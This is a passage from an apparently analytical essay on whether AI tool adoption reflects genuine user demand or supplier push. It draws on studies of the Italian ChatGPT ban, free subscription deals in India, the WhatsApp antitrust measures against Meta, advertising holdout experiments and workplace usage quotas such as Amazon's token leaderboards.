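In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban over four months, using data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They found that losing ChatGPT cut output by 6.4%, with the largest losses among novices. They argue that a few days are too short to see the effect, because programmers design, write, test and revise code over weeks. That could explain why the other study found no overall fall, but it does not really explain why novices in that study did better. A longer window also leaves more time for other events to affect one country and not the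 others.

The 6.4% is an average over all the Italian developers, including those who never used ChatGPT. If a third of the developers had been using it, each user would have lost about 19%. That loss is large but believable, since Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which programmers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed about 26% more tasks. GitHub Copilot stayed available in Italy throughout the ban, so both studies measure the loss of one tool rather than of AI in general.

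Neither productivity estimate measures demand. A programmer may want to use a tool that slows her down, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall loss of output during the same week that Italians went looking for ChatGPT.

### When a service fails

Outages are shorter than bans, but they can affect many more people. *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (Valet, 2026) describes a study, conducted with Dominik Rehse, of the outage on October 4, 2021, when a faulty maintenance command took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours. Valet and Rehse used detailed records from the devices of about 14,000 people in the United States and Spain to estimate how much extra time people spent on each of the other services per minute lost on Meta's. For example, if people lost 20 minutes on Meta's services and spent 10 more on YouTube, the rate for YouTube would be 0.5.

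Other social media and messaging apps gained the most, but people spent much of the lost time off the device, especially in the United States. People who already used alternatives switched at roughly ten times the rate of those who used only Meta's services. The heaviest users also spent a declining share of their time on Meta over the next four weeks. Valet suggests that people may stay with a service partly because they know little about the alternatives, and that they can learn about them during a disruption.

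Researchers could use the same method when an AI assistant has an outage. If Meta AI went down for an afternoon and its users opened ChatGPT, they evidently wanted some AI assistant. If they did nothing, its place inside WhatsApp might be the main reason they used it. But people can also easily wait for a service that will probably be back by evening. Those who relied only on Meta during the 2021 outage hardly switched either, and they can't all have been indifferent to WhatsApp.

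An outage has one advantage over most experiments in that it removes the tool for everyone at once, so people's responses reflect their friends and colleagues losing it too.

### Free subscriptions in India

Indian phone companies have given away AI subscriptions on a scale no researcher could afford. In July 2025, Airtel offered its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search engine, worth about $200. CFi.CN's *Perplexity印度免费AI一年后收入不降反升60%* (2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks apps. Perplexity's monthly users in India rose from at most 2.6 million before the offer to a peak of 22 million. Airtel customers could claim the free year until January 2026. Downloads then fell by more than 90%, but 14 million people were still using the app in July 2026.

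Perplexity gained more than 11 million lasting users after the offer, but it was already growing quickly, so the offer may not have caused all of that gain. BusinessGhana's *Perplexity sees India as a shortcut in its race against OpenAI* reports 2.8 million Indian downloads in the quarter before the offer, seven times as many as a year earlier. If monthly users had also grown sevenfold over the following year, Perplexity would have had about 18 million in July 2026 without any offer, more than it actually had. Growth that fast rarely lasts, so the offer surely added users, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how many.

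Most of the 14 million were probably not paying either. Only about a tenth of the downloads during the offer came in its first month, so most free years had not run out by the end of July 2026. The 14 million figure shows that many people keep using Perplexity while it is free.

Perplexity's revenue from Indian subscriptions and in-app purchases rose by about 60% after the offer closed. Sacra, which researches private companies, dates the rise to between February and mid-August 2026. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) presents it as a sign that the free offer is starting to bring in revenue. CFi.CN cautions that nobody can yet separate people who chose to pay from people who forgot to cancel. But forgetting can't explain any rise before July, because none of Airtel's free years had ended by then. In those months, people who wanted the paid version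 may have started paying because they could no longer claim it for free.

A better test would compare Airtel's customers with those of its larger rival, Jio. Perplexity's deal was exclusive to Airtel, and Jio's customers got no similar offer until October 2025. Google then offered them 18 months of Google AI Pro, its paid Gemini plan, worth ₹35,100 according to Bordoloi (2025) in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*. From July to October, only Airtel's customers were offered a free AI subscription through their operator. A researcher should compare all customers of each company, whether or not they claimed an offer, because those who did were probably keener on AI to begin with.

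Jio has since closed its offer to new users (Chouhan, 2026, *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users*). The first free subscriptions last until about April 2027, so there can't yet be evidence of how many people will pay afterwards.

OpenAI also gave Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheaper paid plan, starting on November 4, 2025. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026), the plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels. OpenAI offers some users who try to cancel three months at ₹99 a month. Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, reports that this offer may appear when they give price as their reason and name Gemini as their alternative. A count of people who stayed will therefore combine those who think the plan is worth ₹399, those who think it is worth ₹99, and those who forgot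 to cancel.

OpenAI could partly separate these groups by looking at what people paid and how much they used the plan after it renewed. Someone who pays ₹399 and opens ChatGPT every day probably wants it, while someone who pays and never opens it has probably forgotten to cancel.

### Meta AI in WhatsApp

Meta has pushed its assistant in two ways. It put Meta AI into WhatsApp, and it later shut rival assistants out.

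Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened a case about the first of these on July 30, 2025. The AGCM alleged that Meta had imposed its assistant "without any prior request from users", according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*, and was concerned that Meta could bring WhatsApp's customers into the market for AI assistants without competing on merit. On October 15, Meta changed its terms to ban other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's business software, effective January 15, 2026. The AGCM widened its case in November and imposed interim measures in December.

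On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rivals' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. It provisionally found that Meta dominates consumer messaging in Europe and abused this position by refusing rivals access they used to have (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). In March, Meta had let rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee had the same effect as the ban.

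Both authorities assumed that placement influences which assistant people use. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, said that people had been able to use their preferred assistants in WhatsApp, and that the market could tip while the investigation continued (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Her warning about tipping is a prediction about what people will do, and it could be right even if most of them slightly prefer ChatGPT. People who strongly prefer it would presumably open ChatGPT's own app.

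Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that its fee had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta said it would appeal. It complained of "regulatory overreach", saying that OpenAI and other large companies would get for free a product that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

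The main case is still open. The law firm Steptoe explains in Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* that the Commission will have to establish whether access is indispensable to rivals or just attractive. A researcher could gather evidence on this from what people did around four dates:

| 2026 | What changed in the EU outside Italy | What a researcher could look for |
|---|---|---|
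| January 15 | Meta's ban took effect | Whether people who used rivals in WhatsApp moved to Meta AI, opened the rival's own app or stopped |
| March 4 | Meta let rivals back for a fee | Whether any rivals returned at that price |
| May | Meta offered a month of free access | Whether people resumed using rivals |
| About June 16 | Deadline for restoring free access | Whether Meta AI lost any users it had gained |

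Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports the month of free access. One free month might not have persuaded a company to rebuild its service, so a weak response in May would be poor evidence of what users wanted.

Italy could serve as the comparison group. PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* reports that the Commission left Italy out of its case because Italian measures were already in place. The AGCM had sought those measures to suspend the restrictions for Italy's 37 million WhatsApp users. If Meta AI gained users faster in France and Spain than in Italy after January 15, and lost that lead after June 16, the exclusion of rivals would be the most likely reason.

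The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT would leave WhatsApp after January 15. If it left in Italy too, the comparison works only for the assistants that stayed. The AGCM had also proposed to stop Meta from making Meta AI more prominent in WhatsApp. If the final measures did this, Italians differed from other Europeans in two ways, and the data could not separate the effect of having rivals from the effect of a less prominent Meta AI.

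The comparison also would not measure the effect of adding Meta AI to WhatsApp, because Italians had it too. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to compare countries that received Meta AI on different dates.

### Gemini and the judgment against Google

An American court found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, where it had paid to be the default on phones and in browsers. The court's remedies also limit how Google can distribute its assistant, Gemini, to prevent the company from using the same tactics for AI.

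According to the Department of Justice, which brought the case, Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Gemini. It may not require phone makers to carry Gemini to get any other Google app, or tie payments for one app to the placement of another. It can still share revenue with companies that keep Gemini on their devices, but it can't require them to keep it there for more than a year.

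The court presumed that defaults influence people enough to keep rivals out of a market. This does not imply that people dislike Google's products. Google has responded that people choose it for its quality, and the search experiment partly supports both sides.

The date of the ruling is of little use to researchers because the new rules applied to every American phone maker at once. The one-year limit could be more useful because it gives phone makers regular opportunities to change assistants. Suppose a phone maker replaced Gemini with another assistant on phones sold after a certain date. A researcher could compare people who bought the same model just before and just after that date, and use another phone maker's customers to allow for general growth in AI use. The main difficulty is that phone makers may choose assistants their customers already like, in which case the new default would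 partly result from demand.

Perplexity has already created a similar event. Sacra reports that an April 2025 partnership preinstalled it on millions of Motorola phones and gave buyers of new Razr and Edge 60 models three months of the paid version. Buyers of other brands could be the comparison group.

### The growth of ChatGPT and Gemini

ChatGPT is the strongest case for demand pull. OpenAI released it in November 2022 as a website and had no phone, browser or office suite to put it in. A year later, it had about 100 million weekly users, according to a company figure that Kreitmeir and Raschky cite. Most of them must have gone to the site and created an account, so defaults and bundles can't explain much of the growth. Few employers can have required ChatGPT so early. That leaves two of the five push channels, publicity and price, since the basic version was free.

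OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The later growth is weaker evidence of user demand than the first 100 million users, because by then OpenAI had given away subscriptions in India and people had been able to find ChatGPT inside other companies' products, including WhatsApp.

Gemini had much more help from its owner. Google makes Android, which runs most of the world's phones, and Alphabet measured Gemini's growth over a year that began in the same month as the Jio offer. In that year, to October 2026, the app went from 650 million monthly users to just over a billion, an increase of about 54%. ChatGPT grew at almost the same pace. It had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, and 1.2 billion eleven months later, an increase of roughly 50%.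 The two growth rates are too similar to show which product came with the phone.

Google's distribution may have made up for weaker demand, or Gemini may have improved enough that people would have sought it out anyway. The two totals also cover different periods. Someone who opens Gemini by accident once a month counts as a monthly user but would be missing from most weekly counts.

Google could learn more by splitting its total by type of phone. iPhone owners generally have to download the Gemini app, while many Android phones come with it. If Google made Gemini more prominent on Android and use then grew faster there than on iPhones, the difference in growth would be a difference-in-differences estimate of the push's effect, provided that use in the two groups had followed similar trends before.

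### Who adopts a built-in assistant

Who adopts a tool can also hint at why. In American tracking data from the months after ChatGPT's release, Valet found that early users of generative AI were disproportionately young and male, and already did a lot of productivity-related work online. Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, found a very different group using Wendao, an assistant built into Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform. Customers can open Wendao at any time from a floating icon.

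Of the 31 million people who logged in to Ctrip during two weeks in July 2025, 6.1% had tried Wendao. The share varied between groups:

| Customers | Had tried Wendao |
|---|---|
| Under 24 | 4.6% |
| 50 and over | 10.7% |
| Men | 6.0% |
| Women | 7.1% |
| Silver loyalty tier | 4.7% |
| Black Diamond loyalty tier | 12.8% |

People who had tried Wendao also spent an average of 797 minutes on Ctrip, compared with 355 for everyone else. Yan and colleagues warn that heavy users may be more likely to try Wendao because they see its icon more often.

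A rough calculation shows that exposure could account for nearly all of this gap. The average for all customers was about 382 minutes. Suppose that each minute on Ctrip carried the same small chance of tapping the icon for every customer, and that time on Ctrip followed an exponential distribution, with many light users and a few very heavy ones. Customers who tapped the icon would then average twice the overall mean, or about 764 minutes, even if they had no special interest in AI.

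The age difference is harder to explain in this way. After Yan and colleagues adjusted for activity on Ctrip, customers over 50 were still 4 to 5 points more likely to have tried Wendao than those under 24. Older customers may find it easier to ask a question than to guess the right keywords. Attractions, which are often hard to search for by keyword, made up 42% of requests. Wendao may therefore meet a real need among people who would never have looked for a chatbot. If so, both the icon and their own demand contributed to their use.

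A single chat also shows only that someone tried the assistant. About one in ten of the people who had tried Wendao sent a request that the researchers could observe between June 10 and August 15. Most people don't plan trips very often, so this doesn't show that the others disliked it. To separate interest from exposure, Ctrip could move the icon into a menu for a random group of customers and count how many still opened the assistant.

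## Advertising, publicity and imitation

Publicity was one of the few push channels that could have helped ChatGPT in its first year. Advertisements, news coverage and other people's enthusiasm can help people find a tool they would have wanted anyway, but they can also make people want a tool they otherwise wouldn't have.

### What an advertisement does

Economists usually distinguish three ways advertising can raise sales. It can inform people about what a product does and what it costs. It can persuade them by changing what they want without telling them anything useful. Or it can make the product more enjoyable to own, as when a campaign gives a watch prestige and its owner likes wearing it more.

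Suppose the accountant learns from an advertisement that an assistant can reconcile two spreadsheets. She has that problem, tries the assistant and finds that it works. Her use is demand pull, because she would have done the same after reading a plain description, which is the neutral setting for publicity when calculating the push share. If the advertisement only gives her the impression that everyone else in her profession already uses an assistant, and she signs up for that reason, her use is push.

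Prestige fits the definition badly because the push share holds V fixed, and an advertising campaign can raise V. If she enjoys using an assistant because her clients have seen it on billboards, her enjoyment is real, but the supplier produced it and it may fade when the campaign ends.

One campaign can work in several ways at once. The Dartmouth, the student newspaper of Dartmouth College, reports that in spring 2025 OpenAI put up billboards in American cities encouraging students to prepare for finals with ChatGPT. Such a billboard might give a student a useful idea or make her worry that her classmates are already ahead. OpenAI also cut the price for students by making ChatGPT Plus free during finals.

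### Withholding advertisements at random

Comparing use between periods of heavy and light advertising usually overstates the effect of advertising, because companies advertise when and where they expect demand. For example, visits to ChatGPT's website dip in the summer, when school is out. If OpenAI advertises to students in May but not in July, advertising and use will fall together, even if the ads have no effect.

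A company can avoid this problem with a holdout, which means withholding its advertisements from a randomly chosen group. Because the choice is random, that group should otherwise be similar to the people who see the advertisements.

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran large experiments of this kind at eBay, which was paying search engines to show its advertisements above the ordinary results. Advertisements shown to people who had typed the company's name had no measurable short-term benefit, presumably because those people would otherwise have clicked the free link underneath. Search advertisements appear to work very well because people who click them often buy something, but many of those people were already looking for eBay.

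For searches that didn't mention eBay, advertisements increased purchases by new and infrequent customers. But eBay spent most of the money advertising to regular customers whose purchases did not change. This is roughly what one would expect if the advertisements mainly informed people, since regular customers had little left to learn. Across the experiments, returns were a fraction of non-experimental estimates.

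Holdout tests need a lot of people. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 experiments with American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide. The intervals were so wide because most people buy nothing in a given week and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation of spending was often ten times the average.

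A standard formula shows what this implies. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/d)²

people, where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose an advertisement must raise spending by 4% to pay for itself. Then σ/d is 10 ÷ 0.04, or 250, and each group needs about 980,000 people. To tell a 4% increase from a 5% increase, the company must detect a difference of 1%, which takes nearly 16 million people per group.

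Adoption is easier to measure than profit, because a person either used the tool this week or didn't. If 20% of people use an assistant each week, the standard deviation is 0.4, and about 100,000 people per group would be enough to detect a rise to 20.5%, which an AI company could easily manage.

A simple holdout would not separate information from persuasion. To do that, the company would need one group that sees nothing, one that sees a plain description of the tool, and one that sees the real advertisement. If 20%, 22% and 25% of these groups used the assistant, the advertisement would have added 5 percentage points, but only the 3 points from persuasion would be push. To measure the effect of prestige, which depends on what other people have seen, the company would have to advertise in some cities and not in others.

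### The reflection problem

A holdout also misses part of the effect if people who saw the advertisement tell friends who did not. Knowing how much people copy one another would therefore help, but this is hard to measure from data on who uses AI.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) reports that 87.4% of natural science students at Middlebury College in Vermont used AI during the semester, compared with 53.8% of literature students. The same gap would appear if science students picked up the habit from each other, if their courses set more work that AI does well, or if the kind of person who chooses science likes new software.

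The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993. A simple model of an office shows why it is so stubborn:

yᵢ = a + bȳ + cx̄ + dxᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is how much person i uses AI, xᵢ is how much writing her job involves, and the bars mark office averages. The coefficient b measures imitation. The coefficient c measures the effect of working in an office that does a lot of writing, which may, for example, have bought better tools. Her own workload has the effect d, and eᵢ covers everything else. Averaging over the whole office, with e averaging zero, and solving for ȳ gives

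ȳ = [a + (c + d)x̄] ÷ (1 − b)

Average use is therefore a multiple of average workload and adds no information beyond what workload already provides. We can estimate from the data only d and one combined coefficient on x̄, equal to (c + bd) ÷ (1 − b). Suppose both are 0.5. Then b could be 0.5 and c zero, which means strong imitation, or b could be zero and c 0.5, which means no imitation. If similar people also choose to work together, e no longer averages zero in each office, and imitation becomes even harder to measure.

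Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only what people believe about others. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, asked 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries to guess what share of similar firms had invested in AI. They then gave a random half the true figures for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy. On average, firms had underestimated investment in their own country by 14 percentage points. Firms that saw the figures planned to put 10.13% of next year's investment into AI, compared with 8.33% in the control group. The effect came mainly from what firms learned about others in their own country.

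Shared circumstances can't explain that difference, though firms do not always carry out their plans. Why the figures mattered is less clear. Firms may have concluded that AI must be more profitable than they had thought, or they may have feared losing ground to competitors. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in less concentrated markets, which suggests that competition was at least part of the reason. Demand is better informed when a firm has learned something useful, but a firm that invests only to keep up might prefer that no firm invested at all.

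### Popularity as a sign of safety

Individuals also take other people's choices as information. Cao, Dong and colleagues interviewed 21 American users for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026). Fourteen of them chose a tool mainly for its popularity, and 10 of those 14 took popularity as a sign of better security and privacy. One participant reasoned that any problem with ChatGPT would affect everybody else too, and called such tools "big enough that I feel fairly safe using" them.

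The study had 21 participants, mostly daily users recruited through Prolific, so it can't show how common this reasoning is. The reasoning is partly sound, because a company with many users attracts more scrutiny and has more to lose from a scandal. But a data breach harms each person just as much when it affects millions of others.

Popularity is also weaker evidence when people follow each other. If a hundred people examine an assistant carefully and a million more adopt it because it seems popular, the million adoptions add nothing to what the hundred learned. Cao and colleagues report that security information published by companies rarely influenced people's initial choice, often because they found it incomplete or not credible. Many users may therefore be relying on others to have evaluated a product when few have.

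Some of the popularity may itself come from supplier push. Suppose a phone maker preinstalls an assistant on 50 million phones and the supplier announces 50 million users. Someone with a different phone reads the figure, decides the assistant must be good, and downloads it. She chose freely, and an experiment on her own phone's defaults would show no push, but she would not have downloaded the assistant if it had not been preinstalled on other phones.

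### When users would rather nobody had the product

People may follow others in adopting a product because they have learned something that suggests they will like it, or because not using it has become unpleasant. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) describes products that people choose to use but wish did not exist.

Let X be the share of other people who use a free product. A person gets u(1, X) if she uses it too and u(0, X) if she doesn't, both compared with a world in which nobody has it. Then

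value of keeping the product = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the product's existence = u(1, X)

Suppose a student who uses TikTok is $20 worse off than if it had never existed, but would be $70 worse off if she were the only one without it. She would demand $50 to give it up alone, but would pay $20 for everyone to lose it. She is in a collective trap, which exists whenever people would need payment to give up a product alone but would pay to have it taken away from everyone. Ordinary surveys, including those on what people would accept to go without AI, measure only the payment needed to give up the product alone.

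To measure both values, the researchers offered American college students real money in 2023 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They first asked each user how much she would need to be paid to leave by herself, then how much she would need if all the other participating students at her university had been asked to leave too. Finally, they asked her to choose whether everyone, including her, should leave. They promised to carry out a campus-wide deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students.

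| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Leaving when the others have been asked to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone leaving | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 to have the platform gone for everyone, which puts the cost of being left out at about $79 for four weeks. People who still used a platform they wished didn't exist most often said they feared missing out. Non-users also wanted TikTok gone, and including them raised the average payment to $43, according to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

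A general dislike of apps can't account for the social media results, whether the students disliked technology companies or were tired of seeing their friends on their phones. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map and navigation apps. People valued those less when choosing for everyone, but they still wanted a substantial payment to lose them.

The averages may not hold for all students, since only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Those who refused probably valued the platforms more. But even 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

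A company can profit from a trap by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which use green bubbles for texts with Android users, making those users stand out. Advertising can have the same effect. A billboard that convinces students they will fall behind without AI raises demand even if it doesn't change their opinion of the tool.

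### Parents, students and AI

The closest test for AI is in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026). Parents of teenagers stated the most they would pay for a three-month Claude Pro subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. They gave an answer for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One participant in a hundred received either the subscription or a cash bonus, depending on their answer for the situation closest to the actual share.

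The average rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers, and it was more than 60% higher at the highest level of use than at the lowest. Answering all four questions in a row might have led parents to give answers that fit a pattern, so the researchers also ran a version in which each parent saw only one question. In that version, the average was $17.98 when 20% of other teenagers were users and $26.02 when 80% were.

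Half of the parents in the main experiment, chosen at random, also read about a study in which students who had used AI for a semester scored nearly 20% lower on a later test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but would pay about as much for it as the other parents. They were also more likely to say that no student should be allowed to use AI (57%, compared with 44%). Stronger warnings in a later experiment reduced what parents would pay, though the amount still rose with other teenagers' use.

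In separate experiments, hearing that more teenagers used AI had no significant effect on parents' opinion of it or on their support for a ban. If parents had simply taken popularity as a sign of quality, their opinion should have risen and their support for a ban fallen. Among parents who let their child use AI but supported a ban, the most common explanation, given by about 20%, was that children without AI would fall behind.

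This is good evidence of pressure to keep up, but it is less direct evidence of a trap than the social media experiment. The researchers did not ask parents what they would pay for all teenagers to lose AI, and parents could say they supported a ban without giving anything up. The sample may also be unusual. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that only 49.9% of respondents passed the question checking that they understood the payment rules.

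The evidence on students is more mixed. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) describes a RAND survey from December 2025 in which 62% of students used AI for homework and 67% thought that using it for schoolwork harms critical thinking, so at least 29% must have been in both groups. *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student?* (2026) found that students felt some pressure to adopt an AI study companion to avoid being at a disadvantage, and suggests that this pressure could lead even sceptical students to adopt one.

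But a student who thinks AI is bad for her may use it because she has an essay due tomorrow, whether or not her classmates use it. Others don't think it is bad for them. At Middlebury, 68.5% of students believed that AI improved their understanding of course material.

Researchers could find out whether students are in a trap by asking them the same three questions that the TikTok users answered, but about a whole course giving up AI for a month. The method would also work for colleagues who compete for promotion, as long as their managers weren't demanding that they use AI.

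### Neither plain pull nor plain push

A parent who buys AI so that her teenager isn't the only one without it might well go on buying it even if every supplier moved its defaults, bundles, prices and publicity to neutral. Her purchase would then count as pull when the push share is calculated. Pull normally matters because it suggests that people are better off with the tool, but in a trap like this one they may not be.

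Her purchase isn't plain push either, because this kind of trap can arise from competition for grades or jobs without any supplier's involvement, although a supplier can also start one. Suppose a company gives free subscriptions to 30 of the 100 students in a school year, and the parents of another 20 then pay for AI so that their children can keep up. The company gave those 20 families nothing, and each chose deliberately to buy. Payment is normally the strongest evidence of demand, but all 20 families might still vote to ban the product.

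## Employers who buy AI or require its use

At work, a manager or a purchasing department often chooses the AI tool, and the people who use it may have no say.

A firm that buys AI assistants for its staff usually expects to profit from them, so the purchase can reflect the firm's own demand, though bundling with other software or fear of competitors may also have pushed it to buy. If the firm then requires an accountant to use her assistant every week, her use results from push unless she would have used it anyway. The same account can reflect both the firm's demand and push on the employee, so researchers have to say whose demand they are measuring.

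| | Worker would use AI if free to choose | Worker would not |
|---|---|---|
| Employer wants AI used | Approved use | Use only because the employer requires it |
| Employer does not | Unapproved use | No use |

A supplier's figures can't distinguish between the two cells in the top row. They also don't show unapproved use, because a worker's personal account looks like any other consumer's.

Requiring a tool can be reasonable. Employers have long chosen software that their staff would not have picked, and the firm may benefit even if the employees who use it do not. But compulsory use is not evidence that a tool is worth having, so the firm has to look for that evidence in its results.

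### Four measures of adoption at work

Claims about workplace adoption usually rest on one of four measures, which answer different questions.

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Licences bought | The employer thinks AI is worth the price | Whether anyone uses it |
| Accounts active | Workers open the tool | Whether they would do so if nobody required it |
| Tasks done with AI | How much of the work involves AI | Whether the tasks needed doing, or AI helped |
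| Output improved | The employer gains | Whether workers wanted the tool |

The measures can differ widely even within one group of workers. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 66 large firms working with Microsoft gave Copilot licences to a random half of 7,137 workers. The firms did not require anyone to use Copilot for particular tasks. Over 90% of those with a licence tried it at least once in six months, but the average worker used it in 41% of weeks. In the last two months, about 37% used it in any given week.

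Adoption in that group would be 100% if measured by licences, as in Microsoft's published Copilot seat numbers, but 37% if measured by weekly users. The weekly figure is fairly good evidence of workers' own demand because they were free to ignore the tool. It may still be too high for workers in general, since the firms had volunteered to be early adopters and may have recruited keen staff.

Dillon and colleagues could measure how people spent their time but not how much they produced. Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, but the firm benefited only if they did something useful with that time.

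### Targets and leaderboards

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools each week and tracked their token use on internal leaderboards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily*. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models read and write. Staff told the Financial Times that they had run needless tasks to raise their totals, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing".

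Amazon said the figures would not count in performance evaluations, but several employees believed, with some reason, that managers were watching them anyway. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* quotes an employee who began inflating their ranking after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough.

The Financial Times published its report on May 12, 2026, and Amazon dropped the tracking within weeks. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (Rogelberg, 2026, *AI productivity gains are real but so is bad management*). Amazon, however, said that employees had built the leaderboard as a beta project and that it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Employees who spoke to 404 Media for *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* suspected that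 the real reasons for the shutdown were cheating and cost. In its revised guideline for engineers, Amazon admits that AI metrics are flawed but still counts them, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026).

At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it showed more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per worker. No one types or reads that much text, but AI agents can use that many tokens because they repeatedly reread files and their own earlier steps. A few people who leave agents running could account for much of the total, so it doesn't show how many of Meta's workers wanted to use AI, or how many used it at all.

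There is a serious case for targets. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's leaderboard sounded unhealthy, but he also told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of the engineer's own salary on tokens and became five to ten times more productive. Even if that is true, an average engineer who spent as much might not gain as much.

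Amazon is also an unusual employer because it profits from AI as a supplier and investor. Roytburg notes that nearly half of Amazon's profits in a recent earnings report came from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic. Tom's Hardware points out that companies plan their data centers using figures that combine AI use by their own developers and by paying customers. If the developers are running needless tasks, those figures overstate demand.

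### How a target spoils the count

The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A simple model shows why. Suppose a worker would make u queries a month if nobody were counting. Her employer demands T queries and imposes a penalty F if she falls short. Each pointless query costs her k in time and annoyance. She will make up the difference with pointless queries if

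k(T − u) < F

If a worker who would have fallen short of a usage target adds just enough queries to meet it, her count equals the target. With a target of 200, a worker who would have made 20 queries and one who would have made 150 both show 200, so the employer can't tell which of them finds the tool useful. Only the counts of workers who would have exceeded the target anyway still reflect their own demand.

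*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Chinese medical-device company that opened an internal AI assistant to its staff in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees got a warning the first time they missed the target and could be fined 200 yuan if they kept missing it. The fine was about 2% of average monthly pay, or roughly 200 minutes' wages. For an employee who faced the fine and was 100 queries short, making up the missing queries would take less time than earning 200 yuan if each took under about two minutes, and repeating an old question takes seconds.

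By the end of June, 59.1% of employees had tried the assistant. The mandate accounted for at most 75% of them, a figure that assumes none of those who started after the mandate would have done so without it. Some surely would have, since the assistant was only a month old when the mandate began. The company imposed the mandate everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group for estimating how many.

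In July, after complaints, headquarters lowered the target to 100. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query, so they could see how people met each target.

| Among employees who used the assistant | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the target exactly | 12% | 11% |
| Exceeded it by more than a tenth | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

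Headquarters had announced the change in an ambiguous memo. Nineteen branches adopted the lower target immediately, others did so later, and 15 kept the old one through December. Gong and colleagues used this variation in a difference-in-differences analysis to estimate the effect of the lower target. It cut use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, of which 26.0 were repeated or off-task. The other 2.7 were work-related, and that decrease could be due to chance.

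Monthly sales rose by 7% among the sales staff whose results Gong and colleagues could see. They worked in only eight branches, though the estimate changed little when the researchers left out any one branch. The staff may have sold more because they wasted less time on queries or used the assistant better.

The 31% may understate how much of the use was pointless. An employee who needs 40 more queries by Friday can ask sensible questions about her products without needing the answers, and a classifier would count those questions as work. Employees who had clustered around 200 queries cut their work-related queries when the target fell, which suggests that some of those queries had been padding too.

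### Surveys of refusal

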